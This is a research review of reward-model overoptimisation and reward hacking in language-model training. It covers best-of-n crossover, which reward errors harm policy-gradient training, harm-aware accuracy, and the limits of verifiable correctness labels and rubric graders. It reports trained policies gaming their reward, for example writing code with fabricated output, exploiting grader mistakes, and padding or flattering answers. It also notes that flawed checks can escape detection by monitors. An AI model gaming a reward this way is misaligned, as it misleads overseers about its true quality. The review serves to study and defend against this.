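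Kwa and colleagues proved that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that it is light-tailed with no upper limit and that the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found nothing useful to a cheating policy. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and gained about 0.02 points of reward. This makes the catastrophic case look unlikely for reward models of that kind, though 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Best-of-n selection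 is less exposed, because it can only choose among the n responses it has drawn. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy reward best-of-n can reach grows only as a power of $\log n$.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to best-of-n selection when the true reward has a maximum, as it does when answers are either right or wrong.

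| Error in the score | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student's t (heavy tails), independent | Returns to the average of unselected responses, after any rise |
| Normal, but larger for bad responses | Can end below the average of unselected responses |

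The last row shows that true quality can fall even without heavy-tailed errors. If a reward model's scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones, the highest scores will eventually go to bad answers, even if bad answers score lower on average. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but the first two rows show that it depends on the reward model's errors.

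Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for the turning point. Suppose that the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed. If correct answers score $m$ points higher on average, but the spread (standard deviation) of wrong answers' scores is larger by $s$, the top-scoring wrong answer catches up with the top-scoring correct one at roughly

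$$n^\star = e^{m^2/(2s^2)}$$

Suppose two reward models both score correct answers 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the correct answers' scores have a spread of 1 in both. The wrong answers' scores have a spread of 1.2 in the first model and 1.4 in the second. The models rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one 74% and 72% of the time, so a pairwise benchmark would hardly separate them. But the crossover comes at about 268,000 samples for the first and 23 for the second. The formula is an approximation and is least reliable at small n, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

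Real reward-model scores show some of this pattern. Yano and colleagues had six recent reward models score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and best-of-n accuracy fell at large n in some settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These answers are right or wrong independently of any gold model, so the decline isn't just a disagreement between two reward models.

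True quality does not always rise and then fall. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. In one of these six, accuracy peaked at two samples and then fell. In at least three others, it fell from the start.

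### A ceiling set by the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $D$ nats, the gain in true reward scales roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; D\}}$$

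The derivation assumes that the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. If a policy stays within a KL divergence of $D$ nats from a starting policy that is independent of the rewards, it can gain at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations of true reward. The number of comparisons sets a second limit, because $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The smaller limit applies, so the gain can grow as the square root of KL divergence, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, until it reaches the limit set by the number of comparisons.

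Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then used each proxy to select the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, and 95–96% when they added realistic noise to the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fit about as well, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for the square root. When M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

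The law predicts that the true reward plateaus once the KL budget exceeds roughly $\log M$. It does not predict a fall, because it describes the best that any policy could do within the budget, and a policy can leave part of its budget unused. The true reward of a policy that keeps maximising the proxy can still fall below this maximum. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peaks, which they located using the gold model, so their results do not contradict the older curves. They tested selection and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy.

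### One point on a curve

Robustness is hard to benchmark with a single score because it is a curve, and the score samples it at only one point. In the worked example, the gold score is 0.96 and rising at n = 32, and 0.95 and falling at n = 1,000. Another reward model with $\alpha = 0.605$ and $\beta = 0$ would also score 0.96 at n = 32, the value of n used in one existing test, but it would reach 1.47 at n = 1,000 and still be improving.

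Which of two reward models produces the better policy can depend on when training stops. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to pick the better of two drafts. They gave the policies Elo ratings based on comparisons decided by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. With a judge specially trained for the task, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With the same judge without that training, the policy's rating never reached 803 but was 542 at step 460.

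Measuring at several values of n would recover more of the curve, but only up to the number of responses in the benchmark. Gui and colleagues give an upper bound on how much a reward model's flaws could matter beyond that number. If the flaws are confined to the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of responses, and true reward runs from 0 to 1, the flaws can change the result of best-of-n selection by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. For flaws in the top 0.01% of scores, this bound is 0.003 at n = 32 and 0.63 at n = 10,000.

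## Which errors in a reward model do damage

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ranked item equally, but some errors do more damage in training than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues sort errors by their effect under *policy gradient*, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO and GRPO. Some errors slow or reverse the rise in true reward, some barely affect it, and some speed it up.

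### Probability times advantage

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses. In the simplest model, the policy stores a number $\theta_y$, called a logit, for each response $y$, and gives that response the probability $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_z e^{\theta_z}$. Policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the effect of that change on the average proxy reward $V = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\hat r(z)$. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly raises $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers every other $\pi(z)$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(z)$, so

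$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y) - V\big]$$

The bracket is the response's *advantage*, which is its score minus the policy's current average score. A response's pull on the policy is its probability times its advantage. A response with a positive pull can still become less probable, because probabilities must sum to 1 and other responses may have a larger pull.

In a real language model, responses also share parameters, so making one response more probable tends to make similar ones more probable too. Shang and colleagues account for this by giving each response a list of features, and some of their conclusions depend on it.

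### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The best-known harmful error is an exploit, a bad response that scores above the good ones. The formula also suggests a milder harm. If a bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best response, and starts out much more probable than the best response, the policy can settle on it for a long time. Progress stalls, but this is not reward hacking, because the reward model still gives its top score to the right response.

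An error is usually benign if the reward model scores the response below the policy's current average proxy reward. Suppose that average is 4, and the reward model scores two poor responses 1 and 2, in the wrong order. A benchmark counts an error, but training makes both responses less probable. In idealised training, the average never falls, so a response that starts below it stays below it. However, the error can do harm if the underrated response is the best one available, and a low-scoring response can still become more probable if it closely resembles high-scoring ones.

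The beneficial errors are more surprising. Shang and colleagues use an example in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose there is only one bad response, and the policy starts with these probabilities:

| | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Starting probability | 1% | 93% | 6% |
| Advantage | 0.306 | 0.106 | −1.694 |
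| Pull | 0.003 | 0.099 | −0.102 |

If the policy trains on the true reward, the mediocre response pulls about 32 times as hard as the best one. The best response's probability falls to about 0.13% before it recovers, and the recovery is slow because its pull has weakened further. It takes more than 4,000 of the formula's time units to reach 50%. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and it reaches 50% in about 30 units.

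Shang and colleagues proved that this gap in training time grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks. The proof assumes that the responses share no features. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may be a useful step toward the best one, so scoring it low could do harm. If their features are opposed, the delay is longer and may be permanent.

The trap also appears in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting instructions each, such as starting with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach both, but this stricter reward worked in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the policy learned neither instruction. With some other pairs of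 unequal difficulty, half points worked well and the stricter reward failed. So when full success is rare, giving mediocre work a low score may help or may prevent learning.

### Are errors on improbable responses harmless?

Since pull is proportional to probability, an error on a very improbable response should hardly matter. Shang and colleagues proved a version of this. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set $Z$ of responses, by at most $\Delta$. Training on the two rewards for a time $T$ gives policies whose probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that

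$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting probability of the set and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit on $\pi_0(Z)$ is about 5 in 10 million for one unit of time and 2 in 100 billion for two. Every further unit divides it by about 22,000. For 30 units, the length of the faster run in the example above, it is about $10^{-132}$, so the guarantee is of no use for long runs.

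The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and rarity does delay an exploit. In the same simple model, an exploit that scores one point above everything else takes over in a time roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is its starting probability, so an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

The outlook is worse if training continues to its end point, where the policy exactly maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty. Each response's probability is then its starting probability multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescaled. At $\beta = 0.05$, a one-in-a-million response that scores one point above all others ends with a probability of 99.8%. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed this end point and concluded that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the damage. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only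 the top 10% of responses correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. This is compatible with the previous analysis, which covers short training rather than its limit.

GRPO also partly offsets the rarity of exploits, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of scores within the group. If one response in a group of 64 is an exploit that scores 1 and the rest score 0, the exploit's advantage is 7.9. If half the responses are exploits, each exploit's advantage is 1.

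Experiments confirm that the starting probability matters but does not determine the outcome. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that did not learn to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning them beforehand on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed the exploit, greatly changed what they learned from the same reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied between repeats of the same run.

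Policies fail to find some rare exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two planted biases, one towards a certain tone and one towards a certain format, that policies did not exploit within the usual training time. Both the tone and the format were uncommon in the tasks concerned. The paper suggests that policies would have found the biases in a much longer run, but does not test this.

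### Errors planted on purpose

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared types of error directly. They trained two small models on arithmetic with a program that marked answers right or wrong, and built different faults into the program. Random mistakes slowed training but had little effect on final performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the reason. If mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, they shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to

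$$1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

With both rates at 20%, the gap is 0.6, which still favours right answers.

Consistently rejecting some right answers also mostly caused delay, because the policies learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the program rejected every right answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Consistently accepting wrong answers was worse. When the program accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero, because the policy learned to write code with made-up output.

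Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to whether a trigger phrase tended to appear in right or wrong answers. Common triggers led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rarer triggers faded if they went with wrong answers but could spread if they went with right ones. These phrases had starting frequencies of 5–15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-in-a-million exploits.

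The number of errors at the start did not predict the damage well. One faulty program accepted any answer close enough to the correct number. Another accepted close answers only if they fell on one side of the correct number. The second program made fewer errors, but training with it went worse, probably because its errors all pushed the policy in the same direction.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned part of this analysis into a new measure, *harm-aware accuracy*. It forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. In the notation used earlier for ranking accuracy,

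$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_j r(x,y^-_j) < \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\}\right]$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of a sample of the starting policy's own responses, ten per prompt in the experiments. Three items show the effect:

| Preferred response's score | Rejected response's score | Policy's average | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
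| 5 | 3 | 4 | Win | Win |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Loss | Win |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | Loss | Loss |

Accuracy is one in three, and harm-aware accuracy is two in three. For a weaker policy with an average score of 2.5, the second item would be a loss under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can be misleadingly high. A reward model that scored every response in the benchmark below the policy's average would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, even if it ranked them all wrongly.

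To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times each. They used prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM, another reward model, stood in for the true reward.

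The reward models ranked 14–22% of the items wrongly, but true reward rose in 50 of the 52 combinations of policy and reward model. Most of their errors therefore did no net harm when training made two passes over the prompts with a light KL penalty.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward slightly better than ordinary accuracy did. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rank correlation across the 13 reward models rose from about 0.1 to 0.3, and for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from slightly below zero to just under 0.4. It stayed at about 0.3 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and at about −0.2 for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. The two measures were nearly identical for Qwen because almost no errors fell below that policy's average score. With only 13 reward models, chance could produce differences of this size. When Shang and colleagues computed the measures on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts,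 the correlations were negative.

They also tried giving more weight to items whose responses were probable under the policy, but this did not consistently help. This is not a strong test of whether errors on improbable responses matter, because they kept the weights usable by averaging the probability per token, which removes most of the difference between responses. If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is several quadrillion times as probable as the second, but its weight is only 1.2 times as large.

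### Accurate but slow

A reward model can also slow training without making any ranking errors. Razin and colleagues study *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 for three equally likely responses have 2,500 times the variance of scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, although the ranking is the same. When all the likely responses score close to the average, their advantages are small and the logits barely change. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed for a given gain in reward. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls by a factor of eight.

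Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a few samples. *MMR1* (2025) derives a similar link between variance and progress for GRPO, even though GRPO divides by the spread of scores.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several reward models put on a common scale. One was the stand-in for the true reward with its scores compressed, which kept its ranking perfect but cut the variance to 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. Training on the model with the perfect ranking raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the less accurate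 models worked better than training on the true reward itself.

Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the experiment included a perfect ranker built to train the policy slowly. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall. High variance only makes the policy follow the scores faster. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but true reward rose less because the model was inaccurate.

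Variance at the start is not a complete guide either. In the example with the mediocre response, it is 0.18 under the true reward and 0.04 under the faulty one. Training on the true reward is still more than 100 times slower, because the variance under that reward collapses once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre response.

### How much depends on the reward model alone

In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model InternLM2-1.8B had very different effects on the four policies. Its ranking accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models.

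| Starting policy | Change in true reward | Place among 13 reward models | Win rate against starting policy (GPT judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | Last | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | Last | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | Last | 70.4% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | First | 62.8% |

Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the problem. It was 85.0% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same as for a Skywork model that raised true reward by 0.39. Whether a policy finds a flaw may also depend on chance. When the same Llama model was trained against InternLM2 on a different set of prompts, the average change in true reward over three runs was −0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

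The damage an error does also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so the slow but accurate reward model in Razin and colleagues' experiment would have been ideal for it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports three reward models that performed similarly in best-of-n selection, but under PPO, reward hacking quickly degraded the policies trained on two of them.

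Resistance to hacking thus depends on the policy and the optimiser, as the earlier definition of robustness allows. But the errors belong to the reward model alone, because it scores a particular wrong answer too highly whichever policy wrote it. A benchmark can look for such errors, and it should concentrate on wrong answers with very high scores, which can do damage under any policy that produces them. We cannot tell from the reward model's scores whether a given policy will produce them.

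One way to tell which errors do damage is to check the reward model's scores on the policy's own responses as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 responses per run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not learned to inflate its score. This comparison was possible because the tasks had an answer key, so every response could be marked right or wrong.

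## Marking responses right or wrong with a check instead of an opinion

An answer key lets researchers test a reward model's scores without asking for anyone's opinion. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, does this on a large scale. One part contains human votes between two chatbot answers. The other contains answers to mathematics, science, programming and similar problems, each with a *verifiable correctness label*. This is a right-or-wrong mark from a check, such as a unit test (which runs a program on cases with known results) or a comparison with the known answer. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues say that such labels measure "resistance to reward-hacking".

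The argument for using a check has three premises. First, a test for reward hacking needs a standard that does not share the reward model's flaws, though it may have different ones. If the standard and the reward model both favour long answers, a padded wrong answer counts as a success. Second, opinions from people or language models do share some of these flaws. Third, a check does not share them, because a program that returns the wrong number fails its unit test however long or confident its explanation is.

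### Flaws that opinions share with reward models

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style, they found that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these odds correspond to win probabilities of about 52% and 53%.

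These associations are small and may partly reflect quality. There is less evidence on confident tone. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the same website, lists it as a possible bias, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes it in a catalogue of biases in language models used as judges.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares generated pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, to separate style from substance. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and people judged 100 pairs for each. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while language-model judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. In a sample of those reward models' training data, when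 only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

People therefore share the reward models' preference for lists, but much less of their preference for jargon and vagueness. Model judges may be a worse standard than people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose markdown-formatted answers 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, though the comparison used only 30 pairs. A judge can also have a bias that the reward model lacks. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a significant preference for longer answers in three model judges, but not in a Skywork reward model. The second premise is true of some flaws, and finding out which ones requires measurement.

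### A scorer that only counts length

Frick and colleagues included a scorer that rates answers by length alone. Its agreement with the two kinds of label was very different.

| Standard | Agreement with the length-only scorer |
|---|---|
| Human votes, all prompts | 59.8% |
| Human votes, hard prompts | 59.7% |
| Human votes, programming prompts | 61.4% |
| Correctness, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% |
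| Correctness, mathematics (MATH) | 50% |
| Correctness, science (GPQA) | 48% |
| Correctness, following instructions (IFEval) | 52% |
| Correctness, programming (MBPP-Plus) | 31% |
| Correctness, average | 46% |

On human votes, the length-only scorer beat five of 13 trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, but it came last on correctness. One of those five, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, was the second-best reward model on correctness.

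The length-only scorer averages 49.5% on the four categories other than programming, which is close to chance. On MBPP-Plus it gets 31%, because the longer program was the wrong one in about 69% of pairs. Length therefore does carry information about correctness there, and a scorer that always chose the shorter program would get 69%, ignoring ties. That is higher than any reward model or model judge that Frick and colleagues list except OffsetBias, which gets 74%.

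Using a reward model that scores below chance to choose between two answers is worse than choosing at random, because it lowers average quality, while random choice leaves it unchanged. InternLM2-7B-Reward, one of the trained reward models, scored 73% on MATH but 44% on MBPP-Plus, which suggests that it rewards some feature that tends to accompany faulty code.

Votes and checks were applied to different kinds of pairs, so the change in labels may not explain all of the drop from 60% to 46%. The two answers in a voted pair come from different chatbots, and the better chatbot may also write longer answers. Both answers in a correctness pair come from the same model.

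The MBPP-Plus result also shows a limit of the labels. A unit test's verdict does not depend on length, but it can still correlate with length. If correct answers tend to be shorter, a reward model biased towards short answers, like some that Fein and colleagues tested, will score higher than its ability to judge correctness warrants.

### Mistakes that checks make

Checks also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, finds that programs that compare mathematical answers by rule are almost always right when they accept an answer, but reject 7–14% of correct ones. On general-science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. The usual causes are differences in language, formatting or notation, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Frick and colleagues reduced such errors on MATH with a symbolic solver, which treats 1¾ and 7/4 as equal.

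Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. According to the survey, the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But only about half of those programs were wrong when inspected, so the larger set, which PPE uses, rejected some correct programs.

An answer match also passes lucky guesses. To limit these, Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time. This does little for GPQA, whose questions have four options. A model that guessed at random 32 times would be right about eight times, and the prompt would be kept 97% of the time. Flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer, and *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that rule-based matching ignores the steps. *Curing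 Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a solution that wrongly finds $x=-5$ instead of $x=5$ when the question asks only for $|x|$.

The effect on a benchmark depends on whether the mistakes are random. Let $a$ be the share of "right" labels that are mistaken and $b$ the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the reward model's scores, then on pairs of one "right" and one "wrong" answer

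$$\text{measured accuracy} = \tfrac12 + (1-a-b)\left(\text{true accuracy} - \tfrac12\right)$$

If one label in a pair is mistaken, the two answers are actually both right or both wrong, and the reward model ranks them as labelled half the time. If both labels are mistaken, the correct ranking is the opposite of the labelled one.

One rule-based checker in the survey rejected 10.4% of the right answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, 9% of that checker's "wrong" labels are mistakes, and a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%. If 90% of the answers are right, 48% of the "wrong" labels are mistakes, and the same reward model scores 65%. The checker's mistakes therefore distort scores more on easy prompts, which is a good reason to drop them. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts that a model answered correctly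 more than 90% of the time.

Random mistakes pull every reward model's score towards 50% by the same factor, so they do not change the ranking, but systematic mistakes can. If a check rejects right answers in an unusual notation, a reward model that recognises those answers as right loses points. This is the weakest part of the third premise, since formatting is a matter of style and can affect the result of a check.

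### One record, several accounts of correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a check's mistakes do not, in general, show up in the data it produces. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the check's verdict is the reward, and assumed that the check's only mistakes are accepting wrong answers.

Suppose the check accepts answers A and B. Both may be right, or only A, or only B. In each case, both answers earn a reward of 1 and training changes the policy in the same way, so the complete training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, is equally likely. No monitor can therefore tell from the record alone whether the check has accepted any wrong answers. Even if we know that it has, any method of judging a given accepted answer from the record will be wrong at least half the time under some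 assignment of right and wrong answers that fits the record. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also rejecting right ones.

These results are about guarantees, and outside knowledge can still rule out some of the accounts. For example, we know that a program with its outputs typed in by hand is not a solution. But the results apply to benchmarks as well as to training. Labelling thousands more answers with the same check will not reveal its mistakes, and a reward model that makes the same mistakes loses no points for them. A reward model could easily do so if developers had trained it on the check's verdicts, in which case the first premise of the argument fails.

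Moya and colleagues' remedy is an *audit*, which uses another method to check whether some of the accepted answers are right. This is manageable for a benchmark. If auditors find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen accepted answers, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among all accepted answers is below about 1%.

### Why a fixed set is safer

An audit of a benchmark remains valid because the benchmark's responses are fixed, whereas a policy's responses change during training. Moya and colleagues note that a check would accept the same set of wrong answers throughout training, but the policy can learn to produce them more often.

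If 1% of a benchmark's pairs are mislabeled, no reward model's measured accuracy can be off by more than one percentage point. In training, the error has no such limit. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's answers that the check accepts and $q$ the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The policy's true accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 50% to 80% while $q$ grows from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by 30 points but true accuracy falls from 45% to 40%. Moya and colleagues also identify a feedback loop in which wrong answers contribute more to the next update as their share of the accepted answers grows.

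Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed such a shift at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training. They used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X," for a particular prompt. A language-model grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of marks in the answer's favour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used three stronger models as a reference panel.

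In 10.3% of its verdicts on the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at criteria for which the policy newly gained credit during training, and the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. This share is not directly comparable with the 10.3% because the denominators differ, but its rise shows that the policy was increasingly gaining reward from the grader's mistakes. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

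Training does not always exploit a weak check. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which MBPP's weak tests inflated the reward, but the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. Benchmarks also face some optimisation pressure, because developers choose and adjust reward models to score well on them. That pressure is much weaker than the pressure from thousands of updates based directly on a check's results.

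### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Even a perfect check measures only part of a response's quality. Frick and colleagues assume that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is reasonable for problems with a definite answer, but it gives no way to rank two correct answers. They acknowledge that correctness and human preference do not always align.

Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the stronger grader shows how far a policy can improve on the listed criteria while getting worse on others. When judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

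| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. After training, the policy met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As it met more of the criteria for including things, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The lower rating for factual correctness may therefore come mostly from the number of claims, especially as the judges' instructions tied that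 rating to a count of errors.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The judges without a rubric were still language models giving opinions, and they were instructed to mark down long answers with several mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

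### Hacking that a correctness label misses

A correctness label reveals a bias only when the bias is strong enough to put a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a reward model scores right answers 1 point above wrong ones and adds half a point for padding. It still scores a plain right answer half a point above a padded wrong one, so it ranks every correctness pair correctly. But it also scores padded right answers above plain right ones, so a policy trained on these scores will learn to pad.

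| Behaviour | Why the label misses it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery around a right answer | The answer is still right | Pairs that differ only in flattery |
| Padding around a right answer | The answer is still right | Pairs of padded and plain right answers |
| Right answer from invalid reasoning | The check ignores the steps | Grading the steps as well |
| Accurate but harmful instructions | Accuracy does not make them safe | Separate safety items, as in RewardBench |

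A check can detect flattery that leads the policy to endorse a user's wrong answer. Other flattery matters most in open-ended tasks, where there may be no answer to match. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits in rubric-based training, whereas policies trained on checks mostly exploit the rules.

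Matched pairs are the most direct way to fix a benchmark, and *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs that contrast good answers with hacked ones. Matched pairs can also help repair a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the version with more padding, flattery or another such feature counted as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so those scores barely reflected either the flaw or its partial repair.

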